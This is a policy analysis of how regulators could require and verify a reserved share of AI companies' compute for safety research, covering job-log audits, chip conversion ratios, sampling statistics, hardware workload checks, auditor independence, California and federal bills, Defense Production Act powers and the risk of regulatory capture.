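Dean and Larsen start with a database of every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The entry for a research job must also include its code and datasets, plus links to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started. Without those links, an auditor would struggle to trace the work of thousands of research agents back to a project. For customers' requests, the database records the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trained on the exchange. It leaves out the text if the customer's contract forbids the company from keeping it.

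The company then converts all the hours to one unit and sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else, partly with an AI classifier and partly by hand. It also estimates how much compute sat idle, including in spare machines, broken machines and new racks not yet switched on.

Every two weeks it would publish the resulting shares, along with its method, conversion ratios, estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from the research it had classed as non-capability. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

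### Converting the chips

Suppose over two weeks customers use 440,000 hours on H100s, capability researchers use 200,000 hours on Google's TPUv7 chips, and safety researchers use 300,000 hours on older A100s. A TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and an A100 counts as about a third of an H100.

| Use | Chip | Hours | Share of hours | H100-equivalent hours | Share after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
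| Customers | H100 | 440,000 | 47% | 440,000 | 44% |
| Capability research | TPUv7 | 200,000 | 21% | 460,000 | 46% |
| Safety research | A100 | 300,000 | 32% | 100,000 | 10% |

Counted in plain hours, the company easily meets a 25 percent safety floor. After conversion it is far below one.

The ratios are open to argument because they compare peak speeds, and the A100 comes closer to the H100 on work that depends on memory speed. If a half were the fair ratio for this team's experiments, safety's share would be 14 percent instead of 10. A regulator should probably fix the ratios in advance, so that nobody chooses them after seeing the result.

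### Reading the example disclosure

In Dean and Larsen's example, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, 19 percent to customers, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to programs that check for misuse, while 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent also served customers, but the company later trained on those exchanges, so it is added to capability, which brings the headline figure to 66 percent.

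A reader could conclude that capability research got 16 times as much compute as other research. The company would also miss a 5 percent minimum for safety research, even if all the other research, at 4 percent of the total, was about safety. Leaving idle chips out of the total would raise that share only to 4.3 percent. Counting the misuse checks too would bring it to 8 percent, enough for the company to pass.

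But the reader couldn't tell how much safety research the company did. Some of the 4 percent may have nothing to do with safety, and some of the 64 percent may be safety work that also makes models stronger. The safety share could be higher or lower than 4 percent. A disclosure meant to enforce a minimum share for safety would need to list safety research separately.

### Thirty projects

Dean and Larsen would choose the 30 projects at random in proportion to compute, so a project that used 50,000 hours would be ten times as likely to come up as one that used 5,000. Suppose a tenth of the compute in the non-capability category really went to capability research. The chance that at least one of 30 independent draws lands on it is

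1 − (1 − 0.1)^30 = 0.96

If the mislabelled share were 5 percent, a sample would have a 79 percent chance of including a mislabelled project. At 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent. Even if the share stayed at 2 percent all year, a mislabelled project would almost certainly appear in at least one of the year's 26 samples.

Readers still have to recognise mislabelled work. If they can spot only half of it from the descriptions, the 96 percent falls to 79 percent. An auditor with access to the code would recognise more of it.

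A sample of 30 projects is also too small to measure the error well. If an auditor judged 3 of them to be capability research, the best estimate would be that a tenth of the category was misclassified, but anything from 2 to 27 percent would be plausible. That range equals about one percentage point of the company's total compute if the category holds 4 percent of it, and about six points if it holds 25 percent, so a larger floor needs a larger sample.

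### An error of 6 percent

Dean and Larsen think the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that reports its compute voluntarily has little to gain from a false figure, but under a binding limit it could use every misreported hour to build its next model. Executives might lie, or staff might mislead them. But Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards who have to sign off on a figure to order a lot of checking themselves.

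With additional measures, they estimate, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure. Nobody has tested this at a frontier company. If it means 6 percent of all the company's compute, the worst cases are as follows:

| Rule | Company reports | True figure could be |
|---|---|---|
| 5% safety floor | 5% | 0% |
| 25% safety floor | 25% | 19% |
| 15% cap on capability research | 15% | 21% |
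| 5% left for capability research under the August plan | 5% | 11% |

The error is larger than the 5 percent floor, so an audit of this quality couldn't show that the company had done any safety research. The 25 percent floor would still guarantee 19 percent, several times Anthropic's probable share today. The last row is more worrying, because a company under the August plan could do more than twice as much capability research as the rule allows.

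If Dean and Larsen mean 6 percent of each reported figure, the problem mostly disappears, since a reported 5 percent would mean a true figure of at least 4.7 percent. They seem more likely to mean 6 percent of the whole fleet, because a slowdown depends on how much of the fleet might be doing something else.

A weak check would do little harm at the start, because AI Futures Project set the 5 percent floor low with cheating in mind. Auditors could use that stage to measure their error. Averaging a year of reports would reduce random errors, but not errors that always favour the company.

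### What else an auditor could use

The job log is only one source of evidence. The others differ a lot in what a regulator could learn from them and how soon it could use them.

| Source | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors working inside the company | Whether the labels fit the work | Started at Anthropic, to assess risk |
| Whistleblowers | Large, deliberate misreporting | Usable now, if the law protects them |
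| Cloud providers' records | Total compute rented | Records exist, but auditors need a right to see them |
| Financial reports | A rough split, with legal liability | In use, without a figure for safety |
| Hardware-based checks | Whether chips are training or running models | Research and laboratory tests |

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic regards information about compute as commercially sensitive, so instead of publishing it in full, the company prefers to show it to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions. This arrangement could suit a safety floor, since an auditor could announce whether a company had met the floor without revealing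 how it used its other chips. But METR's job is to assess risk, and auditing a compute log would be additional work.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will produce meaningful oversight. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, says that for evaluators to be independent, AI companies shouldn't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. The letter also says evaluators should have full control over what they publish.

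Even when those conditions hold, an auditor can depend financially on the companies it checks. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of AI model time to investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. An auditor who relies on AI agents to read millions of job records could run up a similar bill. It would be safer for a regulator to charge all the companies a fee and use it to pay the auditor.

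Nobody has settled who should license the auditors. Stan reported that California had passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028, a year after Dean and Larsen want their cap to begin. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, while Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) leaves open the questions of accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability. Both come from firms with a business interest in the answers. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, raises the worry that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This matters less for checking compute use than for assessing risk, because a job's GPU-hours don't get harder to count as models become more capable.

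AI Futures Project suggests that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify the shares if the government imposed harsh penalties. These measures could plausibly expose a large deception, because many engineers would notice if a tenth of the fleet was doing something other than what the company claimed. They would work less well for borderline projects, whose staff may sincerely believe the label is right.

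### Bills and accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their suppliers have separate records of how much compute they provided. These records can help an auditor find compute that isn't in a company's log. Suppose the suppliers billed a company for 100 million H100-equivalent hours, but its log accounted for only 94 million, including idle time. The missing 6 million hours would be more than the 5 million reserved under a 5 percent safety floor.

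A supplier's bill gives the number of chips and hours but not the purpose of each job. Google and Meta own their chips, so an auditor would need to see their purchase records and visit their data centres. Compute is still easier to track than most other inputs to research. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have large amounts of it.

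Auditors would need a legal right to see the compute suppliers' records, which companies don't publish by default. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic's stock-market filing didn't include its contracts to buy compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These suppliers also finance Anthropic or sell its models to their own customers, so their records wouldn't be fully independent evidence.

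Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, then move them as soon as possible to documents that carry real liability, such as financial reports. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that a company can disclose a rough split in such a document. The filing divided an $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 between research and customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

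Financial reports, however, have no line for safety research, and they measure dollars instead of GPU-hours. Financial auditors also concentrate on errors large enough to matter to investors. If a company reported 5 percent for safety when the true figure was 3 percent, its share price might not change, so a law would have to require an accurate figure even when an error wouldn't matter to investors. Financial reports are too infrequent to replace a disclosure every two weeks, but they could confirm the disclosed totals later.

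### The auditors due by December 31

The White House Accord's signatories are due to hire outside auditors, but these auditors may not look at compute. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives their purpose as "to monitor model safety" and doesn't mention compute.

The accord's description of the auditors' work, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, does not cover reserved compute either. The auditors are to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Those controls concern the abilities and alignment of models, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from breaking into other systems. An auditor could find all of them working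 at a company that gave its safety researchers no chips.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The undertaking could still make compute audits easier to start. By January the companies should have auditors under contract with some access to their systems, and a government could ask those auditors to check the job log as well. The auditors would need staff who understand how large computing clusters schedule work.

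### Checks on the hardware

Researchers are also working on ways to check what chips are doing without relying on the company's log. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor to record the electric current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours. A program learned the pattern of permitted work (idling and inference) and raised an alarm when the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference jobs, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

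One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip produced one every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that both sides need to agree beforehand on the steps for determining whether a fault or cheating caused an alarm. Otherwise a company could dismiss every alarm as a fault, or an inspector could treat every fault as cheating.

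Kimpson's method has a more basic limitation for checking a safety floor. It distinguishes training from inference, but safety and capability researchers do both. Sensor readings can't show whether a company is training a model to be more honest or better at coding. They would be more useful for checking the August plan's 70 percent floor for serving customers, though they couldn't distinguish customers' requests from those of the company's own staff.

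Other methods have similar limits. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, which the company thinks could help verify limits on the pace of AI. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording a data centre's network traffic and repeating some computations to check what the operator declared. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that checking training is arguably harder than checking inference, and research needs a lot of training.

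None of this could support a rule that began in January 2027. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy.

Much of this work is meant for international agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) explains that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether each state can tell that the others are complying. A government checking companies in its own country needs this work less, because it can send in inspectors, demand records and question staff under oath.

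### Checks on outside groups

An outside group with a small award doesn't need the kind of audit a frontier company does. An award of 10,000 GPU-hours is worth $20,000 at $2 an hour, and a $5,000 review would cost a quarter of that. Reviewing one in twenty of these awards, chosen at random, would cost an average of $250 per award and still give every group a reason to keep honest records. For an award of 1.4 million hours, worth $2.8 million, a full review would cost very little relative to the award's value.

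The computer that runs the jobs already records the hours used. A small group could state its purpose at the start and submit a one-page account of what it ran at the end, with its code or results. A group with a large award could also report every quarter, as INCITE's projects do, and show who funds and controls it. If a company donates compute to nonprofits to meet its safety floor, its auditor should also confirm that the nonprofits used the hours themselves and didn't hand them back to the company.

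These checks shouldn't let an AI company see its critics' work. If a group uses a company's chips to test that company's models, the company needs to know the account, the hours and the type of chip, but not which weakness the group is looking for. The group could send its plans and results to the pool's managers, who would confirm to the company only that the project qualified.

### Was the research any good?

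An audit can show that a team used its compute, but not that it learned anything. An auditor could confirm that a team spent 400,000 GPU-hours studying deception even if the study was badly designed or repeated old work. Chen and colleagues' agents got useful results from very little compute, so hours are a poor measure of research quality. If a regulator ranked safety teams by hours, the teams that wasted the most compute would benefit.

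Judging the research takes different people and more time than auditing how the compute was used. A panel of safety researchers could pick a few audited projects each year and review them 12 months later. It could ask what the team had set out to learn, whether anyone else had reproduced the result, and whether the company had changed a model or a safeguard because of it. A sound experiment that found no effect should count as good work.

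The panel's verdicts could influence who gets large awards from a reserved pool, but they shouldn't decide whether a company has met its floor. If they did, companies would prefer projects with predictable results, and compliance would become a dispute about scientific merit instead of something an auditor can check from records.

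## Who could impose a reservation, and who might capture it?

No US law yet requires an AI company to use any of its compute for safety research. A company could promise to do so. A government could make it a condition of public funding, tax companies that don't do it, pass a law requiring it, or try to impose it under existing powers. Companies and officials have more to gain from manipulating the stronger measures for their own benefit.

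### Pledges with a penalty

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge risks only its reputation. California's SB 53 could give a pledge some legal force. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general enforces this with a civil penalty, according to the California Legislature. A company that pledged in its framework to reserve 25 percent of its computing power for safety research, and then fell short, would be breaking the law.

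But the company could leave compute out of its framework, or lower the share later and publish its reasons. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, while a 25 percent share would cost Anthropic about $2 billion a quarter, so paying the fine could be much cheaper than keeping the promise.

### Conditions and taxes

Governments often attach conditions to public money. In 2023 the US Commerce Department required chipmakers that wanted more than $150 million in factory subsidies to plan child care for their workers. The government could similarly require an AI company seeking a federal contract or public land to release some compute to outside testers. The company would probably turn down the deal if the reservation cost more than the deal was worth. The law also limits such conditions. Federal courts blocked a 2021 order requiring contractors' staff to get vaccinated, on the grounds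 that the president's power over purchasing didn't extend that far.

Congress could impose a reservation through a tax, which a company can't turn down. A general tax on chips would raise money without moving any compute to safety research, but Congress could instead tax the shortfall between the compute a company provides and a required amount. Suppose a company had to provide 25 million GPU-hours for safety research or pay $3 for each missing hour. It would provide the hours that were worth less than $3 to it in other uses and pay for the rest, so safety researchers might get money when they needed chips.

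### The bills of late 2026

A new statute could set the share directly. No bill so far seems to set a minimum for safety research, but one in California would regulate how companies divide their compute. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 7, 2026. The bill would cap the share of compute that leading developers may use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Companies would also have to wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter.

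Like other caps, this one would let a company give all the freed compute to customers. But the bill would also require companies to report each month how much compute goes to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Enforcing a later minimum for safety compute would require the same figures.

The bill has a reasonable chance of becoming law in some form. In November, a report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap self-improving AI and order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

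Members of Congress have mostly proposed bans and shutdown powers. One bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). A bipartisan bill would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

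A federal law could also help or hurt California's bill. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a "federal floor", which normally means a minimum that states may exceed. If Congress set a maximum instead, it could override California's cap.

One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's August plan, estimated that a new federal law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another replied that Congress passed emergency bills within days after the September 11 attacks and during the pandemic. The four-to-six-year estimate assumes that an agency would write the detailed rule from scratch. Congress could save much of that time by setting the reserved share in the statute, though somebody would still have to define safety research and find auditors.

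### The Defense Production Act

The strongest power already on the books is probably the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. Under it, the president can make suppliers fill defence-related orders before their other orders. If that isn't enough, the president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Commerce Department's rules provide for three kinds of allocation order:

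- A set-aside makes a company hold back capacity for priority orders that the government expects to arrive.
- A directive tells a company to do something or stop doing it.
- An allotment limits how much of a resource may go to a particular use.

A set-aside could reserve 5 percent of a cloud company's AI chips for orders from government testers, but an agency would still need the money to place those orders. It also fits outside testing better than a company's own safety research, which nobody orders or buys. To make a company use a minimum share of its computing power for its own safety research, the government would probably need a directive.

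Any order would have to promote national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include emergency preparedness and protecting critical infrastructure. Tests of whether a model can attack a power grid would fit easily, but basic interpretability research would be harder to justify. Before controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs for it can't be met otherwise without serious disruption. No court has decided whether these powers cover computing power for AI research.

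AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already, with almost no preparation, require companies to slow down. The reader who predicted a four-to-six-year wait disagreed, arguing that the allocation power exists to make factories produce more, and that using it to make data centres do less would reverse its purpose. The reader also pointed out that the Supreme Court had recently ruled six to three that the president could not impose tariffs under a different emergency law.

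Reserving computing power would be a new use of the Defense Production Act, but the government has used the Act to restrict companies before. It rationed steel, copper and aluminium during the Korean War, and restricted exports of masks and gloves in April 2020. In both cases, it steered scarce goods to users it considered more important. A reservation for safety testing would do much the same, whereas a cap meant purely to slow AI would be harder to defend. Congress also has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically, which makes them an unreliable basis for a permanent scheme.

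### Would the companies have to be paid?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The closest precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a federal programme that kept raisin prices up by making growers set aside part of their crop for the government in some years. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, even though the growers might get some money back later. It distinguished this from a limit on how many raisins growers could sell.

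By analogy, a law that made a company give outside researchers free use of its chips would be the most likely to count as a taking. A cap on capability research would be the least likely, because the company could still use all its chips for something else. A safety floor that the company met with its own research would fall in between. Courts usually judge such rules partly by how much they cost the owner and whether they upset expectations that were reasonable when the owner invested. Giving companies notice before they sign their next leases would therefore help legally as well as practically.

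Paying for the compute would solve most of the problem, but it could be expensive. At Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026, 5 percent of its compute cost nearly $500 million, about six times the minimum yearly budget that the Institute for Progress wants for the government's model-testing body. Orders under the Defense Production Act could also be expensive, because suppliers can charge their normal prices.

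A rule requiring companies to publish their safety research would raise a separate legal claim, because US courts treat trade secrets as property. That claim would be weaker if the rule applied only to research begun after the law passed.

### Whoever defines safety

Companies know much more about their research than legislators do, so legislators will probably ask them what should count as safety. Each company has a reason to suggest a definition that covers what it already does. OpenAI did something similar in 2024, when it said its pledge covered safety work across the company.

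SB 53 also became narrower in the legislature. To meet objections, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. These changes don't prove capture, because the higher threshold protects small companies and some of the objections may have been sound. But a safety floor would be seriously weakened if no one could adjust its definitions by regulation, because companies could keep finding new kinds of work that fit the old wording.

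A legislature could let an agency revise the definition in public, advised by researchers who don't work for an AI company or own shares in one. That restriction would exclude many of the people who understand the work best. Frequent revisions would also make planning harder for companies that contract for chips 12 to 18 months ahead.

### A burden that only large companies can carry

A percentage requirement takes the same fraction of compute from every company, but complying also requires lawyers, job logs and audits, which cost money whatever a company's size. If these cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.025 percent of Anthropic's compute spending at its recent rate, but 10 percent for a start-up that spent $100 million a year on compute. A large company might welcome the expense if it kept smaller competitors out.

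In October, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, who still advises him, complained that Anthropic had written a bill circulating in Congress. He also said the bill's threshold for a frontier model, 10^25 computing operations in training, would eventually catch much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The arithmetic supports his second claim. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed would need about 7 million hours to do that many operations. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which plenty of start-ups can afford.

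California's lawmakers have tried to avoid the problem by exempting smaller companies. Becker says his bill would apply only to the five laboratories moving fastest. But an exempt company could still build something dangerous, and *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The government could instead include smaller companies and pay for their audits. At $10 million a year each, auditing 20 such companies would cost $200 million a year.

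### Researchers who need the company's chips

A reservation could also weaken outside criticism of AI companies. If a nonprofit's next experiment depends on chips from the company it is assessing, its staff may soften their report or choose a less contentious question. This can happen without any threat if the company is free to choose who gets compute next year.

Some evidence suggests that dependence already affects what people say in public. In November 2026, a group of critics published the MisAnthropic Statement, which accused Anthropic of using safety branding to win over investors and the public while lobbying for self-serving rules. Hashim and colleagues quote one signatory, Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks, as writing that numerous safety groups had agreed privately but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding". Nobody can check those private conversations,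 and Hendrycks has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI. But the reported fear is plausible, and similar to what testers told Axios about needing to stay on good terms with companies.

Medicine has much more evidence. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and device studies found that manufacturer-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often than others. Companies choosing to test their most promising products could account for part of the gap, but the review concluded that standard measures of study quality didn't explain the gap.

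The best safeguard is to stop the company from choosing who gets the compute. It could hand its reserved hours to a public pool, with awards lasting several years so that one unwelcome report wouldn't end a group's work. For unreleased models, the law would also have to guarantee access. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's plan noted that METR works inside Anthropic only because the company allows it, while bank examiners have a legal right to enter banks.

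With a pool, researchers would lose some useful help from the company's engineers, and urgent tests would take longer to arrange. The power to reward and punish researchers would also move from the companies to the pool's managers, who may answer to politicians.

### Friends and critics of the government

A government that can set a company's share of compute can use that power to reward or threaten the company. An official might approve a friendly company's doubtful project as safety research, or give its nonprofit partners the best chips. If a company had criticised the government, officials might refuse it exemptions and replace its auditors.

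This is a realistic worry in the United States. Hashim and colleagues call the executive branch "capricious" and recall how quickly it moved against Anthropic earlier in 2026. Companies can also feel threatened by an honest official. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring Becker's bill while suing OpenAI and investigating xAI's chatbot. Both actions may be justified, but either company might doubt that the state would treat it neutrally when adjusting the caps.

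AI Futures Project argues that fixed shares are harder to corrupt than expert judgments of risk. If the law requires every frontier company to give safety 25 percent of its compute, an official can't quietly raise the number for one of them. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a company that used its safety share for other work, but the job log would show how the chips were used. But if an assessor puts one company's risk at 2 percent a month and another's at 1 percent, nobody can prove that the difference came from politics.

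The argument is persuasive for the number itself but weaker for the judgments around it, because somebody still has to decide what counts as safety research and which results a company may keep secret. The same percentage can also burden companies very unequally. A rule that 70 percent of compute must serve customers is easier to meet for a company with a popular product than for a new laboratory with few customers. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, recalls that Mark Zuckerberg suggested Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, and adds that cynics might note Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs.

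Leicht also thinks limits on compute are easy to measure and agree on, but fairly easy for companies to game. So fixed shares may protect companies from officials better than they protect the public from such gaming. Risk assessments could close some loopholes, but would give assessors and the government more discretion.

A statute could limit favouritism by fixing the share for several years, making officials publish every exemption, and letting companies challenge decisions in court. But if a company's compute quadruples every year, a fixed share that seemed right when the law passed could be badly wrong before the legislature revisited it. Becker's bill avoids this with quarterly reviews, which give officials four chances a year to favour or punish a company. One of the Institute for Progress's five tests for any policy in this area is that governments should avoid building "a regulatory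 apparatus that is likely to be misused".

### The argument over Amodei's plan

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, David Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). According to Constantin (2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*), he wanted product liability to discipline the companies instead of a system of approvals. He also said concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). After Amodei proposed legislation in November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

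Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Supporters of a common rule answer that a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Some Anthropic employees have asked whether it should stop training better models even if OpenAI carried on. Amodei rejected the idea, according to a *New York Times* essay by Jasmine Sun that Hashim and colleagues quote. If the leading companies agreed to hold back, they could be accused of breaking antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors to limit output. A statute would remove that risk and bind companies that refused to join.

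If liability law made companies pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to run any experiment that prevented more harm than it cost, and nobody would need to define safety research. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest for the dangers that most worry supporters of a reservation.

Sacks may also be closer to some of the proposals than the quarrel suggests. Leicht describes him as favouring more compute for great products and less for a process of self-improvement that might be uncontrollable. AI Futures Project proposes a similar shift towards customers, though Sacks would leave the decision to the companies.

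One test of the capture charge is whether a rule would hurt its supporters less than their competitors. Amodei's five principles don't include a safety share, so the charge concerns testing, audits and the power to block training. Anthropic already does much of the testing and could easily afford the rest, so Sacks has some grounds for suspicion. By contrast, a 25 percent safety floor would be a heavy burden on Anthropic too. But a 5 percent floor would barely affect Anthropic, while any competitor below 5 percent would have to give up chips.
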